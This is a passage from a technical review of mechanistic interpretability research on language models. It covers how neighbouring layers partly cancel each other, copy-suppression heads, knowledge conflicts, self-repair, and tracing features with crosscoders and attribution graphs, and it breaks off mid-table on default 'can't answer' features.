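At the other extreme, the marker that opens every text has no corrections in Llama, and the researchers point out that it has no context to process. However, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that middle layers barely change the stream at a document's first token. If the layers do so little there, the absence of corrections is only weak evidence about how context affects them.

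### Changing one layer and watching the next

A negative cosine doesn't show that layer i+1 responds to layer i, because both could depend on something earlier. Patrawala and colleagues tested this directly by rescaling layer i's contribution before the next layer received it:

input to layer i+1 = x(i) + (1 + α) c(i).

Layer i's contribution is unchanged at α = 0, doubled at α = 1 and removed at α = −1. As α increased from −1 to 1, the cosine between the two layers' contributions became more negative, almost linearly. The researchers plotted five randomly chosen tokens at each of a range of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, and found this pattern wherever neighbouring layers normally oppose each other. So what layer i+1 writes depends on how much layer i writes. In the terms used here, this is good causal evidence of suppression, but it doesn't show that any known candidate is being suppressed.

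The result at α = −1, where layer i's contribution is missing, is harder to interpret. Layer i+1 often wrote in the same direction that layer i would have, especially in early layers. If layer i+1 only removed mistakes, it would have had nothing to remove, and its output should not have tended to point that way.

Layer i+1 might move the amount of some direction in the stream towards a fixed value, as a thermostat does with temperature. Let s be that amount after layer i, and suppose layer i+1 adds 0.5 × (0.6 − s). If layer i normally brings s to 1, layer i+1 normally adds −0.2. It adds −0.7 if s is 2, and +0.3 if s is 0. This reproduces the trend without any wrong candidate.

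The layers may also do similar jobs. At α = −1, layer i+1 receives x(i), the same vector that layer i received, so it would naturally write something similar. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a contribution puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. They add that the positive cosine may come from self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed one, rather than from ordinary correction.

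Neighbour correction also complicates tests for competition. If a researcher strengthens the object reading at one layer and the new-subject reading doesn't weaken, the next layer might have removed much of the added vector before it could have any effect. Patrawala and colleagues found that corrections stop keeping pace with very large amplifications, and they suggest this may be why steering models often requires such strong interventions.

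### Which parts does the next layer remove?

An average cosine of −0.2 can result from two different operations. Let p, q and r be perpendicular directions, and suppose layer i writes 2p + q. Layer i+1 could write −q + 2r, which removes q and leaves p alone. Or it could write −0.4p − 0.2q + 2.19r, which removes a fifth of both. Both give a cosine of −0.2, but only the first could amount to rejecting one feature and keeping another.

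To tell these apart, Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's Jacobian, a matrix J that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. If a small vector v is added to the input, the layer's contribution changes by about Jv. Suppose that Jv = λv for some number λ. The stream then leaves the layer with (1 + λ)v instead of v:

- With λ = −1, nothing of v is left.
- With λ = 0, v passes through unchanged.
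- With λ = 0.5, v grows by half.

Vectors with this property are eigenvectors, and λ is the eigenvalue. The researchers averaged J with its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged), which gives a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. They took 50 cases in which a layer opposed the one before it and 50 in which it did not. In each case, they split the earlier layer's contribution into components along these eigenvectors and looked at the eigenvalues for the 50 largest components.

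Without opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around 0, but with opposition they formed two groups, a larger one near −1 and another near 0.5. So the later layer nearly cancels some parts of the earlier layer's contribution and strengthens others, rather than shrinking all of it evenly.

The 50 directions account for only 15% or a little more of the variance in the earlier contribution, so the test leaves out most of it. Patrawala and colleagues describe the corrected part as small in the conference abstract, but in the later version they describe the reinforced part as the smaller one.

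A layer can also have an eigenvalue of −1 without removing a feature. Suppose layer i+1 adds 5 − s along some direction, where s is the amount already there. The eigenvalue is −1, but the stream always leaves with 5 units in that direction. The layer has overwritten what layer i put there with a value that could be larger. The Jacobian measures how the output changes with the input, not what the layer writes on a normal run.

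Averaging J with its transpose creates a further problem. Take a layer that re-encodes the object reading from a to a′, so that for each unit of a in its input it adds −a + a′. With a and a′ as coordinates, its Jacobian and the averaged matrix are

| J | | Average with transpose | |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The averaged matrix has eigenvalues of about −1.21 and 0.21. Under the test, this layer counts as correcting one direction and reinforcing another, but it has only moved the object reading to a new direction. If layer i had just written a, the cosine between its contribution and this layer's would also be strongly negative, at −0.71. Re-encoding could therefore produce both the negative cosines and the two groups of eigenvalues.

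### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, after its attention heads have gathered more context, removes those that don't fit. They call this "propose and reject". Their example is the token "202" in "1,808,202". One layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove "hundred" and "thousand", leaving "million" because the whole number is in the millions.

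This would resemble the weighing of interpretations that a rise and fall seems to suggest, but the example is hypothetical. The researchers didn't look for these three features and say they don't explicitly test the hypothesis. They offer it as a way to organise their results, several of which fit it. Corrections are selective, happen somewhat more often with more context, and depend on both attention and MLPs.

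The MLPs seem to do most of the correcting. Their outputs oppose those of the previous layer's MLP and earlier attention blocks, while attention outputs tend to align with each other. This is consistent with attention heads collecting context that MLPs use to remove features, but also with other kinds of correction.

The token "202" has the highest average number of corrections in the Llama data, 16.7, but this supports the example less than it seems to. Llama's tokenizer splits a year such as 2024 into "202" and "4", so many of the 265 occurrences are probably the beginnings of years, where the choice between thousands and millions isn't likely to matter much.

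Even if the account of "1,808,202" were right, it wouldn't show that the features compete. Layer i+1 could remove "thousand" because of the earlier digits, whether or not "million" was present. To test for competition, researchers would have to strengthen "million" without changing the text and see whether the next layer then removes more of "thousand".

### Other explanations

Normalisation might explain the partial cancellation more simply. Because it removes information about the stream's length, a layer might write more than needed as a safety margin, and the next might trim the excess. Patrawala and colleagues found two results against this as a full explanation. Trimming should reduce the whole contribution, but the Jacobian test suggests that the next layer changes only parts of it. The cancellation also persists in models that normalise differently.

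OLMo 2 normalises each block's output instead of its input, which gives the block access to the stream's length. Its neighbouring layers still oppose each other, so input normalisation isn't necessary for the effect. Gemma 2 is weaker evidence because it normalises both input and output, and its blocks still receive a rescaled stream, though it shows even stronger opposition than the original Gemma. GPT-2 normalises its inputs and shows no opposition, so input normalisation isn't enough to produce the effect either.

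Opposition between neighbours could still help limit the stream's growth. If 20 layers each added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, the total would have length √20, or about 4.5. If neighbouring vectors instead had a cosine of −0.2, the squared length would be 20 − 2 × 19 × 0.2 = 12.4, and the length about 3.5. But a mechanism that only controlled length could shrink everything in the stream. It would then oppose the contributions of distant layers too, which Patrawala and colleagues generally didn't find.

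Layers might also clear out information once the network has used it, as in the "memory management" that Elhage and colleagues proposed. Patrawala and colleagues find the timing odd, because only one later layer can use the information before it is removed. However, one layer could be enough, because attention runs before the MLP in each layer, and heads at later tokens can copy a vector before the MLP removes it from the original position. The scaling result is stronger evidence against this explanation, since a layer that only clears out old information shouldn't write more of that information when it is missing.

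Comparing different tokens also tests whether the opposition comes from a shared offset. If layer i always added the same vector and layer i+1 always subtracted it, their contributions would oppose each other even at different tokens, but the average cosine between contributions at different tokens was close to zero. This check doesn't rule out an offset specific to each word, because the compared tokens were usually different words. Comparing layer i's contribution at one occurrence of "bank" with layer i+1's contribution at another, in an unrelated sentence, would show how much of the opposition comes from the word alone.

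To distinguish between the remaining explanations, researchers could let layer i+1 run normally and then put back what it removed. If the layers propose and reject, this should make a particular wrong answer more likely, such as a continuation that treats "1,808,202" as a number in the thousands. If the removed vector held information the network no longer needed, the output should barely change. If layer i+1 had re-encoded the information, removing the new copy should damage the output, and restoring the old copy might repair it only if later layers can still use it.

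Researchers could also hold layer i's contribution fixed and change only the context that reaches layer i+1's attention heads. If layer i+1 removes features because they don't fit the context, it should remove different ones when the context changes. If it trims excess length instead, it should remove much the same thing in both contexts. This would be a stronger test than counting corrections on different kinds of token, because it changes the context without changing what the earlier layer added.

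### Refinement and stages of inference

Many of the accounts of depth that came before neighbour correction describe gradual improvement. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer moves the stream a little in a direction that reduces the model's prediction error. If every layer took a small step along the same path, the contributions of neighbouring layers would have positive cosines. The findings in Llama 3 and the other four families count against that simple version of the hypothesis.

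These partial cancellations don't rule out refinement in general. If the best value for some coordinate is 10, one layer could move it from 0 to 12 and the next could move it back to 10. The second step reverses part of the first, but both bring the coordinate closer to 10. The reversal corrects an overshoot and involves no alternative answer.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that models work in four stages. Models first combine nearby tokens into words and names, then build features from context, turn those features into predictions, and sharpen the predictions. The researchers present this scheme as a hypothesis, and the boundaries between stages are fuzzy. They studied Pythia, GPT-2 and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In most of the network, deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers preserved 72 to 95% of the original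 accuracy, but changing the first layer severely damaged performance.

Lad and colleagues describe the third stage as a kind of vote, in which many neurons raise or lower the probabilities of particular tokens. These votes could simply add up in the stream without any neuron responding to the others, so they need not involve a contest between candidates. The final stage, residual sharpening, sounds closer to rejection because it involves neurons that lower the probabilities of tokens. They suggest that these neurons may delete old features, suppress invalid tokens or adjust the model's confidence. In some Pythia models, however, the prediction becomes less sharp in the last layers.

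Residual sharpening and neighbour correction are probably different processes. Lad and colleagues describe sharpening in three model families, but Patrawala and colleagues found no neighbour correction in two of them, GPT-2 and Phi. In the five families where they did find correction, it is strongest well before the final layers, while sharpening happens in the last few.

Fernando and Guitchounts borrowed a method from neuroscience and treated the stream as a system that changes over time, with layers as the time steps. They recorded it at the last token of 1,000 WikiText passages and plotted the value of each entry against how fast that value was changing. On average, the curves made 10.7 rotations over the 64 half-layers of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was shuffled. But a value always increases when its rate of change is positive and decreases when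 it is negative, so almost any sequence that repeatedly goes up and down will trace loops on such a plot. A network that partly reverses its own steps would produce these loops without alternating between answers.

Fernando and Guitchounts also moved the stream to different points on a two-dimensional map of its usual states and ran the remaining layers. After changes in the middle of the network, the stream tended to move back towards its normal path, while changes at layers 0 and 31 had more erratic effects. They interpret the return as possible self-correction. However, the inserted vectors specified only the two map coordinates and used average values for everything else, and the control path came from a single prompt. They acknowledge that the intervention may not reflect how the model handles subtler changes. A return to the normal path on this map also doesn't show that the model has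 recovered a particular interpretation.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

No one seems to have independently replicated neighbour correction across the five families, but two studies measured something similar. Liu and colleagues computed the angle between neighbouring contributions in Pythia, which was not among the seven families, and described the correlation as weak. A cosine of −0.2 is an angle of about 102 degrees, only 12 more than a right angle, so "weak" could mean either no opposition or as much as was found in Llama.

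Liu and colleagues conclude that most middle layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging, partly because the loss they attribute to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Averaging doesn't require any layer to respond to the one before it, but the scaling test shows that layers in Llama do. A network could still combine averaging with correction. Liu and colleagues note that their statistics can't show what an individual layer does.

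Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's contribution with the whole stream instead of with the previous contribution. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten grade-school maths problems, the earliest layers mostly added to the stream, and the rest of the first half mostly opposed it. Around the middle, the cosine between contribution and stream became positive, and later layers mainly strengthened existing directions. The opposition occurs in broadly the same layers as neighbour correction. However, the stream includes the previous layer's contribution, so a layer that opposes only that contribution could appear to oppose the whole stream.

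They also skipped individual layers and found that skipping one in the first half changed what later layers wrote much more than skipping one in the second half. Layers in the second half still mattered for predicting the next token, but skipping them at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. So if the network settled on a reading of "the bill" in the second half, the result would have little effect on how it processes the words that follow.

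If models weighed candidates for longer on difficult questions, later layers should matter more for those questions. Csordás and colleagues tested this on competition math problems of varying difficulty and on questions requiring varying numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples per level. For each level, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the layer's effect on later computation. The average didn't increase with difficulty or the number of steps. This is evidence against deliberation that uses more layers for harder problems, but a model that always compared candidates in the same few layers would give the same result.

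## Attention heads and neurons that suppress candidate answers

Research on neighbouring layers shows one layer's output opposing another's, but not which answer, if any, this affects. For some attention heads, researchers can identify the exact word that the head suppresses, so they can ask whether suppression settles a choice between interpretations or only changes how confident the model is.

### Copy suppression

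Given the fragment "All's fair in love and", a language model can make the mistake of repeating a word it has just seen, which gives "All's fair in love and love". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe a head in GPT-2 Small that mainly works against this mistake. They call it L10H7, which means head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero, so it sits in the second-last of the model's 12 layers. It works in three steps:

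1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. At "and", the head attends back to the earlier "love", because the stream already points towards "love" as the next word.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

Suppose "love" has a logit of 6 and "war" has 5, and the head subtracts 2 from "love". Considering only these two words, the probability of "war" rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and the model's answer changes. If "love" starts at 9, the same subtraction lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.88, and the answer stays the same. So whether the head changes the answer or only the model's confidence in it depends on how far ahead the suppressed word was.

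McDougall and colleagues checked the second and third steps using the head's weights. They gave the head an idealised input containing only the prediction of a single word. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended more to that word than to any other. For 84.7%, attending to the word made it one of the ten words whose scores the head lowered most.

They then measured how much of the head's behaviour this explains in ordinary web text. At each position, they kept the head's output from only the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly. From that output, they kept only the part that lowers the word's own logit. They compared this stripped-down head with one whose direct effect on the logits they had replaced with its average:

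share explained = 1 − (KL divergence with the stripped-down head) / (KL divergence with the averaged head).

Both divergences are measured from the model's normal output. The result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where replacing the head's output with its average changed the model's output most. The 76.9% is a share of one head's direct effect, not the share of predictions that the head improves.

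None of the three steps depends on whether "love" makes sense after "and". The head suppresses "love" because the model is predicting it and it has already appeared, so this is suppression in the sense defined earlier, but not competition with "war". Strengthening "war" in the stream might even make the head suppress "love" less, because normalisation would then reduce the share of the stream that points towards "love".

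McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. The heads may keep the model from being overconfident, meaning that its predictions come true less often than their probabilities imply. L10H7 spreads probability over more words and reduces overconfidence, whereas most other heads do the opposite. However, the paper also states that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this. Alternatively, early heads may copy too much, and later ones may learn to compensate. Under either explanation, the head could be making repeated words less likely in general, without evaluating the particular sentence.

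Suppression can also make a model more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads to sort numbers. On some training data, one head learned to copy numbers and the other to suppress the same numbers. Removing the second head left accuracy unchanged but made the predictions slightly less confident. The suppressing head can't be responding to the copying head's output, because both are in the same layer, so a head can suppress a candidate without correcting anything.

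Individual MLP neurons can also lower the logits of particular tokens. McDougall and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that found such neurons, one by automated methods and one by hand. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that whole late MLP layers tend to suppress whichever token is currently most likely. A layer that does this to any leading token is adjusting confidence, and it could do so without representing the second most likely token.

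### Copying comes before suppression in training

A suppressing head is useful only if it has something to suppress. In *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026), Dahiya and Blondin studied this over the training of three Pythia models. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They subtracted John's logit from Mary's and counted an answer as correct if the difference was positive.

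Early in training, the models became worse than chance at preferring the right name. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred it on only 31.7% of prompts, even though it was still getting better at predicting text in general. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, went through a similar phase.

Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the problem to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. They selected the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name is repeated. This improved the logit difference in all three models, by between 0.29 and 0.80. When they changed only the name that these heads read at the first mention of "John", the heads' support moved to the new name, which is good evidence that they copy the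 name itself.

The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished 160-million-parameter model did almost nothing at this stage. It gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. To test whether what this head learned could fix the early model, Dahiya and Blondin copied in the finished head's weights and changed nothing else.

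| Model | Logit difference at the low point | After the transplant | Share of the gap to the finished model closed | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35% | 69% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 68% | 89% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 41% | 81% |

The early models must already have contained most of what the head needs, since the head worked when applied to their own activations. But the head is only part of the solution, because removing it from the finished models still left accuracy between 78% and 99%.

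Suppression clearly helps the model reach the right answer here, but the order in the study's title is the order of events during training. The study doesn't show that a trained model promotes "John" at one layer and suppresses it at a later one, or that the head compares the two names. The rule "lower the name that appears twice" would give the right answer without using any information about Mary. One test would be to weaken the model's representation of "Mary" and check whether the head still lowers "John" by the same amount.

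The detailed account holds only for these three models. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 training runs and OLMo. In these models, disrupting information about the repeated name helps early in training and does harm later. They didn't establish whether the same copying and suppressing heads cause these reversals, or why copying develops first.

### A stored fact against the prompt

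"John" and "Mary" both come from the prompt. In other experiments, one candidate comes from the prompt and the other from what the model learned in training, which looks more like a contest between two sources of evidence. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They built 10,000 of these from statements that the model completes correctly without the false sentence.

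GPT-2 Small ranked the false answer, "Google", above "Apple" in 96% of cases. Pythia-6.9B, a much larger model, ranked the false answer higher in about 70%. The stored fact outranked the false answer more often when the two were similar in meaning, and did so almost 45% of the time for the most similar pairs in Pythia-6.9B.

Ortu and colleagues then calculated what each head adds directly to the two logits. In GPT-2 Small, two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70% of the contributions that favoured the stored fact. L11H10 also does copy suppression. Both heads attend to "Google" and do little to raise the logit of "Apple", so the stored fact gains mainly because they lower the logit of "Google".

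Despite this suppression, the average logits of both answers in the logit lens rise through the layers, from below 1 to around 15, because other heads add more to "Google" than these two remove. An answer's logit can therefore rise while a component suppresses it, and it can also fall without any component suppressing it.

Ortu and colleagues tested the heads' influence by multiplying the heads' attention to "Google" by five, the most effective of the four multipliers they tried. "Apple" then scored higher than "Google" in 50% of cases, up from 4%. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the figure from 30% to 50%. The measure compares only the two companies, so lowering the score for "Google" far enough counts as a success for "Apple" even if a third word scores highest.

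Removing both heads from GPT-2 Small reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so in normal operation the heads changed the model's answer to the fact in only about 3.5% of cases. In nearly all the others, they made "Google" less probable without changing which answer was most probable.

Ortu and colleagues call this a competition of mechanisms, but their experiments don't establish competition as defined here. They changed how strongly the heads act on "Google" without testing whether strengthening the stored trace of "Apple" makes the heads lower "Google" more. If the heads are only doing copy suppression, the stored fact is irrelevant to them, and they should also lower "Apple" when the prompt agrees with that fact, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple".

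### Later work on knowledge conflict

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the finding that particular heads matter, but their roles now look less fixed. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced the main result of Ortu and colleagues and found that the heads' effect varies considerably with the subject of the fact, especially in larger models. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads favouring the prompt and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. The combined effect of several interventions is also not necessarily the sum of their separate effects.

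A model might first choose between the prompt and its prior knowledge, then produce that source's answer without weighing "Apple" against "Google". *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes an experiment in which Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose between these two sources. They found a single direction in one layer that can be adjusted to make the model rely more on one source or the other. But the fine-tuning trained the models to make this choice, so it may have created or strengthened that direction.

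If a model weighed what it had learned in training against a contradicting passage in its prompt, well-established facts should be harder to override than uncertain ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found little sign of this in four of the five models it tested. Given a single contradicting passage, these models followed it in 97 to 100% of cases for low-certainty facts and 94 to 99% for high-certainty ones. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show, so models might still weigh the two when the passage is less persuasive.

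A model can also fail to give a stored answer when the prompt offers no alternative. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues that put irrelevant text before questions that models could otherwise answer. Across six models, the known answer was missing from the response in more than 60% of cases. A passage about medieval poetry contains no evidence about who directed *The Dark Knight*, so losing that answer can't be the result of weighing evidence against it.

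### When suppression lowers the right answer

L10H7 and L11H10 appear in several studies because researchers often use GPT-2 Small, so we can compare what the same heads do with different prompts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) adds a case with questions about capitals, using 15 countries and 15 phrasings.

| Prompt | Word that the heads lower | Is it the right answer? |
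|---|---|---|
| All's fair in love and | love | No |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to | John | Yes |
| Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by | Google | Yes according to the prompt, no according to the facts |
| As we all know, the capital of France is | Mainly France | No |

In every row, the suppressed word is already in the prompt and earlier components are promoting it. The suppression happens whether or not the word is the right answer. In the second row, the heads suppress "John" even though it is the right answer, but too weakly to change the model's answer. Suppression alone is therefore not evidence that a model has found and corrected a mistake.

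In the capitals experiment, the logit lens shows "France" appearing at layer 9 and the right answer, "Paris", overtaking it at layer 10, after which both lose probability. When Lv and colleagues blocked the two negative heads, "Paris" gained only slightly, because most of its decline came from the rest of the final layer.

In the final layer, many heads attend to the first token of the prompt and add common tokens such as "the", "and" and the full stop, which makes "Paris" less likely. The final MLP then adds a vector that pushes the residual stream towards an average of the vocabulary, weighted by how common each word is. When Lv and colleagues stopped the heads from attending to earlier positions and subtracted this vector, the average probability of the correct capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%.

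They interpret the final layer as a guard against overconfidence, though they call their explanation of the MLP anecdotal because they could test it only in GPT-2 models. No other city competes with "Paris" here, but lowering its probability may also be reasonable, since the sentence could continue with "not" or "located". The decline was much smaller when the prompt began with examples that named other capitals, which made it clear that a city should come next.

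Late layers can also make the final answer worse. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a series of examples with either correct or incorrect answers before each question. Predictions in the early layers were similar in both cases. They diverged sharply at what the researchers call a critical layer, after which accuracy declined steadily if the examples were incorrect. The researchers found late heads that copy false information from the examples, and removing these heads reduced the decline.

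In this experiment, the right answer can become less probable because heads promote a wrong one, even if no component directly suppresses the right one. A readout from the middle of the network would be more accurate than the output, so a later prediction isn't necessarily a more considered one. Copying the examples' labels isn't always an error, though, because if every example labels a happy review "negative", the user may want the labels reversed.

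### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (April 2026) go further in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, claiming that models often work out the right answer and then suppress it. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers across all three.

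They then trained linear classifiers to read the count from the models' activations. At the last token of the word, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate at most layers, even for words they had not seen in training. Using the logit lens, Datta and colleagues also tracked a gap at each layer:

gap = probability of the answer the model finally gives − probability of the correct answer.

The gap grew towards the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, it rose by about 9 percentage points across the last attention block and 8 across the last MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the correct count, and that the network reweights coexisting correct and incorrect hypotheses.

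The gap can't support this conclusion because it was measured only on questions that the models got wrong. On those questions, the wrong count must end up more probable than the correct one, so the gap has to be positive at the output. If both counts are improbable in the middle layers, the gap must also grow, whether or not any earlier layer favoured the correct count.

The gap between the wrong answer and the correct one can also grow while the correct answer becomes more probable. Suppose both answers have a probability of 0.01 before the last layer, and afterwards the wrong one has 0.50 and the correct one 0.30. The gap has grown from 0 to 0.20, but the correct answer is 30 times as probable as before.

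Another possible explanation is that some of the information never reaches the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, and the last layers may then fall back on a default such as "1". In Qwen2.5-3B, their classifiers were clearly less accurate at that position than at the end of the word. A classifier can also detect information that the model itself doesn't use.

Patching gives some direct evidence that at least one head suppresses the correct answer. Datta and colleagues took activations from a prompt on which the model preferred the correct count and inserted them into a run on an altered prompt. Inserting the activations of one late head in Qwen2.5-3B made the model favour the correct count less, by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. To show that late components cause the mistakes, researchers would need to remove those components and check whether the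 models then count correctly. Datta and colleagues describe this kind of fix as future work.

### Self-repair

Removing a component can give a misleading result, because other components may change their output in response. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, another often compensated, which they call the Hydra effect. This also happened in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

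Copy suppression partly explains how the model compensates when heads are removed. In the sentence about John, Mary and the milk, three heads in GPT-2 Small, which McDougall and colleagues call name movers, copy "John" to the output. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score of "John" because the name movers predict it. When the name movers are removed, these two heads have less to suppress and lower the score less. Backup heads, which normally contribute little, also start copying "John". The following invented numbers show how much each group adds to John's lead over Mary.

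| | Normal run | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Backup heads | 0 | +1.2 |
| Total | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The lead drops by only 1.0, although the name movers were contributing 3.0. Self-repair offsets the other 2.0, with 0.8 coming from the negative heads and 1.2 from the backup heads. In the real model, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. They understand the backup heads less well, because these seem to respond to something other than how strongly the stream predicts "John".

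*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested the removal of individual heads in models of several sizes and families, using ordinary text. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers. In Pythia-1B, this was true even of heads in the last layer, which are followed only by the final normalisation and the unembedding. Removing a head's output can reduce the norm of the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up what is left, so the model's output can partly recover without any attention or MLP block compensating.

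Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant, including a head that suppresses an answer. If researchers remove L10H7, "love" reaches the next layer with a higher logit, and L11H10 then suppresses it more. Researchers who remove only one of these heads will therefore underestimate their combined effect, which is a good reason to remove both, as Ortu and colleagues did.

Self-repair, like correction by the next layer, can hide competition between candidates. Copy-suppressing heads could lower a candidate that researchers have strengthened, and backup heads could restore one that researchers have removed.

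Researchers can separate a component's direct effect from this compensation by running the experiment twice, once with later components held at their normal outputs and once with them allowed to change. In the invented example, removing the name movers lowers John's lead by 3.0 when later components are held fixed, which is the name movers' direct contribution. It lowers the lead by only 1.0 when later components can change, which is the net effect of the removal after compensation.

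## Tracing and editing features between input and answer

Removing an attention head shows that the head matters, but one head can carry information about many words. To find out whether one candidate weakens another, researchers need to change a single concept partway through the network and see how the others change. They first have to recognise the same concept at different depths.

### Following one feature through the layers

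Each layer usually has its own SAE, so if a feature for "the bill" as an object seems to vanish after layer 12, it may still be there under a different number and label.

The simplest check is to match features by direction. Researchers take the vector that a layer-12 feature adds to the reconstruction and look for the layer-13 feature whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. If the first vector is a and the best candidate at layer 13 is 0.9a + 0.44c, where a and c are orthogonal unit vectors, the cosine is 0.9 and the two features probably represent the same thing. But if the model has re-encoded the object reading from a to an orthogonal vector a′, the cosine is 0 and the check misses the reading even though it is still present.

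Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched whole dictionaries at once in Gemma 2. They chose the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the features' weights, after adjusting for differences in scale, and found that features persist over several layers. This is compatible with the multi-layer SAE study described earlier, in which many features were active at only one layer on a given prompt. A feature can appear in the dictionaries of ten layers even if a particular prompt activates it at only one of them.

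Matching by direction also treats a feature as one vector, although an SAE gives it two. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, separate the vector that determines when a feature is active from the vector that it adds, and compare each with the model's tokens. In the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features add a vector that favours a coherent group of output tokens, but at the last layer more than half do. The activating vectors show the reverse pattern. They often match a coherent group of input tokens in early layers and almost never do after the first third of the network. So an early feature that recognises "signed" and a late one that favours the comma could both serve the object reading, and no comparison of directions would link them. (Gemma 2 has a different profile, with token-like features common at both ends of the network.)

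A crosscoder makes matching unnecessary by using one dictionary for all the layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It computes

f = ReLU(E(1)x(1) + … + E(n)x(n) + e) and x̂(i) = D(i)f + d(i).

Each feature has its own column at every layer, so a single feature can represent the object reading with direction a at layer 12 and direction a′ at layer 13.

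This design has a serious drawback for studying whether a model drops a reading, because each feature has only one activation for the whole stack. If a feature's columns have lengths 1, 2 and 0.5 at three layers, an activation of 3 gives strengths of 3, 6 and 1.5, and an activation of 1 gives 1, 2 and 0.5. The feature therefore rises and falls across layers in the same proportions in every sentence. A reading that persists after "rejected" and fades after "arrived" would need at least two features, and researchers would again have to match them.

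### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a related tool called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. A concept that persists through ten layers can then appear as one feature instead of a chain of ten similar ones.

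The researchers replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. Its outputs matched the original model's in about half of cases. To study one prompt, they add error terms that correct the transcoder's errors, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The replacement then reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt.

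Holding attention and normalisation fixed also makes everything between two features linear, so the input to any feature is a plain sum:

input to feature t = constant + sum over sources s of (activation of s × weight from s to t).

Each term in the sum becomes an edge of an attribution graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An edge is positive if the source pushes the target up and negative if it pushes the target down, so the graph can show suppression directly if the target is a node.

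A graph describes the replacement model, and the original model could work differently. So the researchers test the main edges by weakening or strengthening features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### A known name and a default refusal

The clearest traced case of one response switching off another comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

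Features that amount to "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks the model a question. Features for a known name or a known answer have negative edges to these "can't answer" features. The invented numbers below show how this works for one of them.

| Source | Michael Jordan | Michael Batkin |
|---|---|---|
| Question from a user | +4 | +4 |
| Known-name features | −6 | 0 |
| Total input | −2 | +4 |
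| Activation after ReLU | 0 | 4 |

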